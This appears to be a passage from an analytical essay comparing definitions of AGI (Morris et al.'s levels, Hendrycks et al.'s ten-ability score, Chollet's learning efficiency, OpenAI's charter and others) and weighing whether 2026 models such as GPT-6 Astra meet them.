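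### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelance contractor, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

Results from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam used company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

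Part of that gap comes from comparing different people. Naam mentions estimates that an expert on a particular project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which could reflect vague instructions and goals that no automatic test covers. Naam also uses a general capability score to predict what METR would have measured, which adds uncertainty.

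Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to establish how large the weakness is.

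Marcus has shifted his emphasis in the same direction. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that people who say AGI has arrived are confusing benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. The data from OpenAI and Google support this criticism better than a list of arithmetic errors would. But agents that finish nearly half of a research company's two-to-four-hour tasks without help have considerable real-world flexibility.

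### Learning from experience

Some of the models' flaws look more like missing abilities than errors. A model can solve a problem after an hour of trial and error and then have to start over the next day, because nothing it did changed its weights. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini programme, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

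Developers can change a model's weights after its release, but new training can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material about passages it was given. After training on this material, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passages without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as it was trained on more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones.

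Long-term memory is a separate problem, because a system could remember a conversation without getting better at anything. Products usually handle it by saving notes and putting relevant ones into later prompts. In research presented in 2025, Di Wu and colleagues asked commercial assistants and long-context models about information scattered through long chat histories, and found that the systems' accuracy fell by about 30%. Because the notes are stored outside the model's weights, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues could give GPT-5 zero for long-term memory in 2025 even though ChatGPT had a memory feature.

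Astra kept a record of its reasoning during its best ARC-AGI-3 run, but once the record was gone, it played no better than before. The ENIAC did not learn either, and nobody thinks this made it less general-purpose. Henry Molaison's case suggests that general intelligence in the everyday sense does not require lasting learning. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form hardly any new memories of facts or events, but he could hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test. He could not, however, have learned a new profession. A model with the same limitation may be competent at a wide range of tasks that fit into one session and still be unable to do jobs that depend on months of experience, unless its notes are an adequate substitute.

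### Uneven skill

A model's success at one task can be a poor predictor of its success at a similar one. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them, and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Differences in the difficulty of the requests may explain some of this. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's results on METR tasks, where it consistently succeeded at some tasks and consistently failed at others of similar length.

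People's abilities are uneven too, and a good surgeon may be a bad driver, but we have a fair idea which human skills go together. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge this. When a person passes a well-designed law exam, we assume that they can handle related questions and tasks, whereas developers may have trained a model narrowly on the kinds of question in the exam. The two accept that the models of 2023 could pass the exams but were not fully qualified to be lawyers.

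This makes a wide range of test results weaker evidence of competence at "pretty much any" information task, because the tests cover only a sample of those tasks. It also means that users who give a model an unfamiliar legal task may have to check the answer to find out whether the model could do it, whereas a client can rely on a lawyer's licence and reputation.

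## What different definitions of AGI say about today's models

A model that passes law exams but whose work on an unfamiliar case needs checking could be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks range from everything computable, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, to only those people are paid to do.

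### Breadth and performance as separate grades

In November 2023, a month after the *Noema* essay, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which examined nine earlier definitions and case studies. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Agüera y Arcas's claim was one of the nine. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is essential but wanted it paired with performance. They argued that a model that can write programs but often gets them wrong has the range but does not yet perform well enough.

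Their scheme grades the two separately. Breadth has only two values, narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Performance has five levels above "no AI", and the examples are from 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
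| 1. Emerging | Like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

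A general system's level depends on how well it does at most tasks. Suppose researchers compare a model with skilled adults on seven tasks, and it scores at the 97th, 95th, 92nd, 70th, 55th, 30th and 10th percentiles. It is Competent because it reaches the median on five of the seven tasks, but it is not Expert because it reaches the 90th percentile on only three. If the researchers add three tasks on which it scores below the median, it drops to Emerging, because five of ten is not most.

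So the models of 2023 were "Emerging AGI". That label only partly supports Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because Morris and colleagues thought the Competent level came closest to what people had usually meant by AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report the same rating for systems from about 2024. The models of late 2026 would probably beat the median skilled adult at many written tasks. Whether these amount to "most" tasks depends on the list of tasks used, and the scheme doesn't include one. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to fill this gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

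### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already included such a list. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus.

They take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by looking for groups of mental tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. It yields ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. Here are their results for two models:

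| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Neither model is AGI by this test. Because the total is a sum, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, both models would have scored zero, since neither could store new memories. A sum is more informative, but it can make a missing ability look minor.

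The two results are from October 2025. Newer models would presumably score higher on reasoning, but if the assessors still gave them zero for memory storage, they could score at most 90%. Henry Molaison, who could hardly form new memories after his operation, would also have failed.

The 100% mark is also harder to interpret than the definition suggests. The sample questions for general knowledge cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't mean the combined knowledge of all educated people, but a typical graduate would probably lose points too, and it would help to know how many.

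Another problem is that psychologists validated these tests on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines several definitions of AGI, calls it an open question whether the adapted items measure the same thing in a machine. For example, a person recalling a short list of digits has to hold it in mind, but a model can have the list in its context window the whole time. The theory's long record with human subjects doesn't settle how to compare people with models, or whether each ability should count for exactly a tenth of the score.

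### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the definitions above in one respect, because its wording doesn't exclude jobs that require physical work, such as plumbing and nursing.

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition requires, depends on how work is measured. Suppose desk work makes up 40% of all working hours but earns 55% of all pay. A system that outperformed people at every desk job and could do nothing else would pass if OpenAI counted pay and fail if it counted hours. Which work is valuable also changes over time. In 1945 people earned their living by calculating trajectories by hand. Machines took over that job, and people were paid for other work instead. If AI keeps lowering the price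 of the work it does well, the remaining valuable work will increasingly be work it does badly.

OpenAI has a partial test of its charter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider impossible to assess. In its GDPval benchmark, professionals in 44 occupations compare a model's work, such as a report or spreadsheet, with an expert's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the expert about 71% of the time. But each task is a single piece of work with a clear brief, so even a perfect score would not establish that the model is "highly autonomous".

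EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves open whether the model meets the company's definition of AGI. The other evidence suggests it doesn't. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, even though desk research is the kind of work that suits them best.

### How efficiently a system learns

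Chollet's definition, from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is about learning. He distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. Simplified a good deal, his formula averages this quantity over the tasks:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are what its designers or evolution built in, and experience is what it has learned from.

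Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.1 and scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2, while the second needs experience of 1 and scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1) = 0.5. They perform equally well, but by this formula the first is four times as intelligent at this task. The harness that replayed recorded human moves on the ARC-AGI-3 games would score zero, because it faced no new difficulty.

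*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Still, defining intelligence as efficient learning has the advantage that a developer can't make a model meet the definition by training it on the answers to a test.

Nobody outside OpenAI can apply the formula to Astra, because that requires knowing everything the company trained it on. The ARC-AGI tests are a substitute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC-AGI results, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. In the ARC-AGI-3 run with OpenAI's own memory features, Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

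If experience starts with the first move of a game, Astra therefore learns more efficiently than people, at least at such games. If experience includes training, Astra has had vastly more than any person, who might read a few hundred million words in a lifetime. A defender of the model could reply that evolution spent a long time preparing people too, and Chollet's formula counts innate knowledge under priors. But nobody knows how to measure that preparation in the same units as a training set, so we can't use the formula to reach a firm verdict on Astra.

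### The case in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that the evidence is clear and that AGI has arrived. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each.

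They use clear cases to explain how much ability is enough for general intelligence. People have enough, while a pocket calculator doesn't, even though its arithmetic is superhuman. They accept that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary. They also reject the common demands that an AGI be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or be a superintelligence, because individual people are generally intelligent without being perfect or knowing everything.

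Erika Johnson of the same university describes the evidence they use, which comes in three tiers:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

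They conclude that current models have reached the first two tiers. The third is not a fair requirement, since hardly any human meets it. For the lowest tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in San Diego in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual people as human.

Inferring intelligence from this evidence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. People judge each other's understanding without looking inside their heads. In the words that Daily Nous quotes, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". The main rival hypothesis is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them. A model like that should fail at truly new problems, so Chen and colleagues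 take success at them as evidence against this hypothesis.

### Bodies, goals and quantities of data

Chen and colleagues think the demand for a body is an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this odd because Chen and colleagues' own definition of AGI is anthropocentric. If AGI means doing what humans can do, including controlling their limbs, the alien might be intelligent without having AGI.

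This is a fair point about the wording, but it is easy to fix by excluding physical tasks, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues all explicitly do. The resulting claim is narrower than the word "general" suggests.

On autonomy, they admit that models do not form independent goals or start anything unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately whenever asked. Will Conner objects that a general intelligence might have to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and that the comparison does not rule this out. He is right that someone who holds this view will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent. Still, the view needs some qualification, because an agent that repairs a program sets itself goals along the way, such as finding out which test fails. It does not choose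 which program to repair, but many employees do not choose their tasks either.

The most important of the three replies is to the objection that children learn a concept from a few examples while models need enormous numbers. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi thinks this overlooks how large the gap is. She argues that an infant learns a language from so little data that it must be recognising patterns, while a model relies on quantity. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) compares the models to a projectile fired from a huge cannon, whose builders point to a bird and announce that they have achieved flight.

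The two chess masters are equally good at chess, but anyone who wanted to know which of them would learn Go faster would look first at the nine-year difference. Chollet would say that they have the same skill but different intelligence. The reply therefore works only for someone who already defines AGI by what a system can do and rejects the definition based on learning.

### Whether behaviour is enough

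Maudlin's look-up table, which gives the right typed answer to everything without being intelligent, is an objection to the informal definition itself. The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin answers that the size doesn't matter. Once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, he says, how large it has to be is an open question, and he takes language models as proof that it need not be larger than the universe.

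That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show. The table does prove that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues only need good answers to be strong evidence of it. Because the table cannot exist, it isn't an alternative explanation for a real model's answers.

His better argument is that the same outward behaviour can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what else we know. If 99 out of 100 students who pass an exam studied for it and one had the answers on a phone, a pass is good evidence of knowledge, but it is poor evidence if half of them had the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text that may include the test, so a model's score should count for less than the same score from a person. The expert tier therefore has to rest on problems that were new to the models, though this doesn't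 show that they lack intelligence.

The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He objects that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence. A concrete list like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues avoids this problem. Feser also denies that we can infer intelligence as the best explanation of a computer's results. He compares computers to the magicians Penn and Teller, who we know only simulate magic because we know they use sleight of hand. Computers, he argues, respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they only simulate intelligence, however good the results.

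The comparison would settle the question if we knew what mechanism produces real understanding. A neuron also responds only to physical signals. Feser can reply that human thought is more than brain activity, as he argues in *Immortal Souls*, but a critic who believes that brains do the thinking can't use that argument.

Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*. He says that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as comparable black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. He thinks this explains the models' behaviour sufficiently without mentioning intelligence. To establish AGI, researchers would need to find behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

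No computer could meet this standard, because its program, data and hardware always fully account for what it does. Vannacci nonetheless says that AGI is possible in principle. The standard also implies, strangely, that people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The asymmetry is real, but we know less about the models than Vannacci supposes. We know that developers trained a network to predict tokens, but that doesn't tell us how it solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

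### From general intelligence to AGI

P. D. Magnus, another philosopher, objects more to the question than to the answer. In *Turing cycles*, he says that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". He says people needed the longer term only because marketers had applied "AI" to every kind of machine learning. Many now use it interchangeably with "superintelligence", he adds, and it makes readers think of Commander Data from *Star Trek*. He also regards human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" rather than one thing, so for him the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

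Going from "general intelligence" to "AGI" is more defensible than it sounds. Legg and Goertzel put the three words together to distinguish broad systems from narrow ones, and in that sense any artificial system with general intelligence is an AGI. Chen and colleagues also state that they don't mean superintelligence. But many readers take "AGI" to mean something more, so a headline about AGI leads them to think a machine can run a laboratory when the evidence shows only that it can pass the exams.

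The argument in *Nature* is right that it is unfair to deny a machine general intelligence for lacking something that most people lack, so neither perfection nor great discoveries should be required. Its claim that today's models have general intelligence is also plausible for written tasks that fit into a session. The argument is weakest in its use of "sufficient" breadth and depth as a criterion. People clearly meet this criterion and calculators clearly don't, but a system that wins olympiad medals and can't learn from yesterday's mistakes resembles neither, so these comparisons don't settle whether it qualifies.

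### The dispute over Astra

Huang and Brockman made their announcements in September 2026 without such a standard. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman predicted that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "it might be about this model". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as later writing that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that at the launch he also left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

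The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark supplied the most impressive score, does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because its games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. Its president, Greg Kamradt, did call Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is not proof, and expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks. He is otherwise rather pleased, because Astra's shorthand notes on the games look to him like the explicit symbolic models of the world that he has argued for years AI needs. He objects that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus applies ten criteria he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and estimates that Astra meets one or two.

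Those ten criteria vary widely in difficulty. Most teenagers could meet one of them, which is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Nearly everyone alive would fail others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. A system could therefore match an educated adult at everything and still miss several of the ten. A low score is good evidence against superintelligence but weaker evidence against AGI.

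Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, which implies that it had not yet arrived. His colleague Vinyals said he would probably have called the models of 2026 AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. Researchers have raised their standards somewhat since 2019, but Astra still doesn't clearly satisfy the definition that Chollet published that year. Learning from experience, which Vinyals finds missing, was already part of the idea by then. Perhaps many people had assumed that any machine able to write good programs could also learn on the job, and noticed that these were separate abilities only when they saw a system that had just the first.

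### A threshold or a scale

The comparison with the ENIAC needs a definition of a particular kind. It must have a threshold, and a system must be able to cross that threshold while still performing badly. The definitions differ on both counts:

| Definition | Test | Verdict | Date of verdict | Threshold or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at nearly any information task a user can describe | AGI | October 2023 | Threshold for generality, scale for competence |
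| Morris and colleagues | Rank among skilled adults at most non-physical tasks | "Emerging AGI" | November 2023 | Threshold for generality, scale for performance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57%, not AGI | October 2025 | Scale, with AGI at the very top |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | AGI | February 2026 | Threshold without an exact position |
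| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | Astra excels at unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize does not claim AGI | September 2026 | Scale |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten difficult tasks | Astra meets one or two | September 2026 | Count out of ten |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not demonstrated | October 2026 | Threshold at a high level of performance |

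The scheme by Morris and colleagues fits the comparison best. It treats a system as either general or not, and a system can be general at the lowest level of performance, much as the ENIAC was a general-purpose computer with a very small memory. Even at that level, the system has to do about as well as an unskilled person, so enough errors can still disqualify it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality for AI agents instead of a yes-or-no test. The fourth level requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains. Using levels seems more accurate for language models, because a model can handle ten kinds of task, a hundred, or nearly all of them. No single feature of its design marks the point at which it becomes general, as conditional branching does for a computer.

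The argument from the ENIAC does not work on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a system with serious flaws scores below 100% and is therefore not AGI, however wide its range. The charter's threshold does not support the argument either, because a system that outperforms people at most work has few flaws that need excusing.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to keep a threshold for AGI without treating it as sharp. The difference between children and adults is real, even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, similarly thinks that "generality has been achieved" and that we will never know exactly when. Brockman's indifference between this model, the last one and the next one also makes sense on this view.

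However, a blurred threshold makes the date harder to defend. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote at Leiter Reports in February 2026 that models had had human-level intelligence for more than two years, including the ones Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote about. But the Turing-test result Johnson mentions and language models' first gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad both date from 2025. The models of 2023 had achieved neither, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for on-the-spot reasoning.
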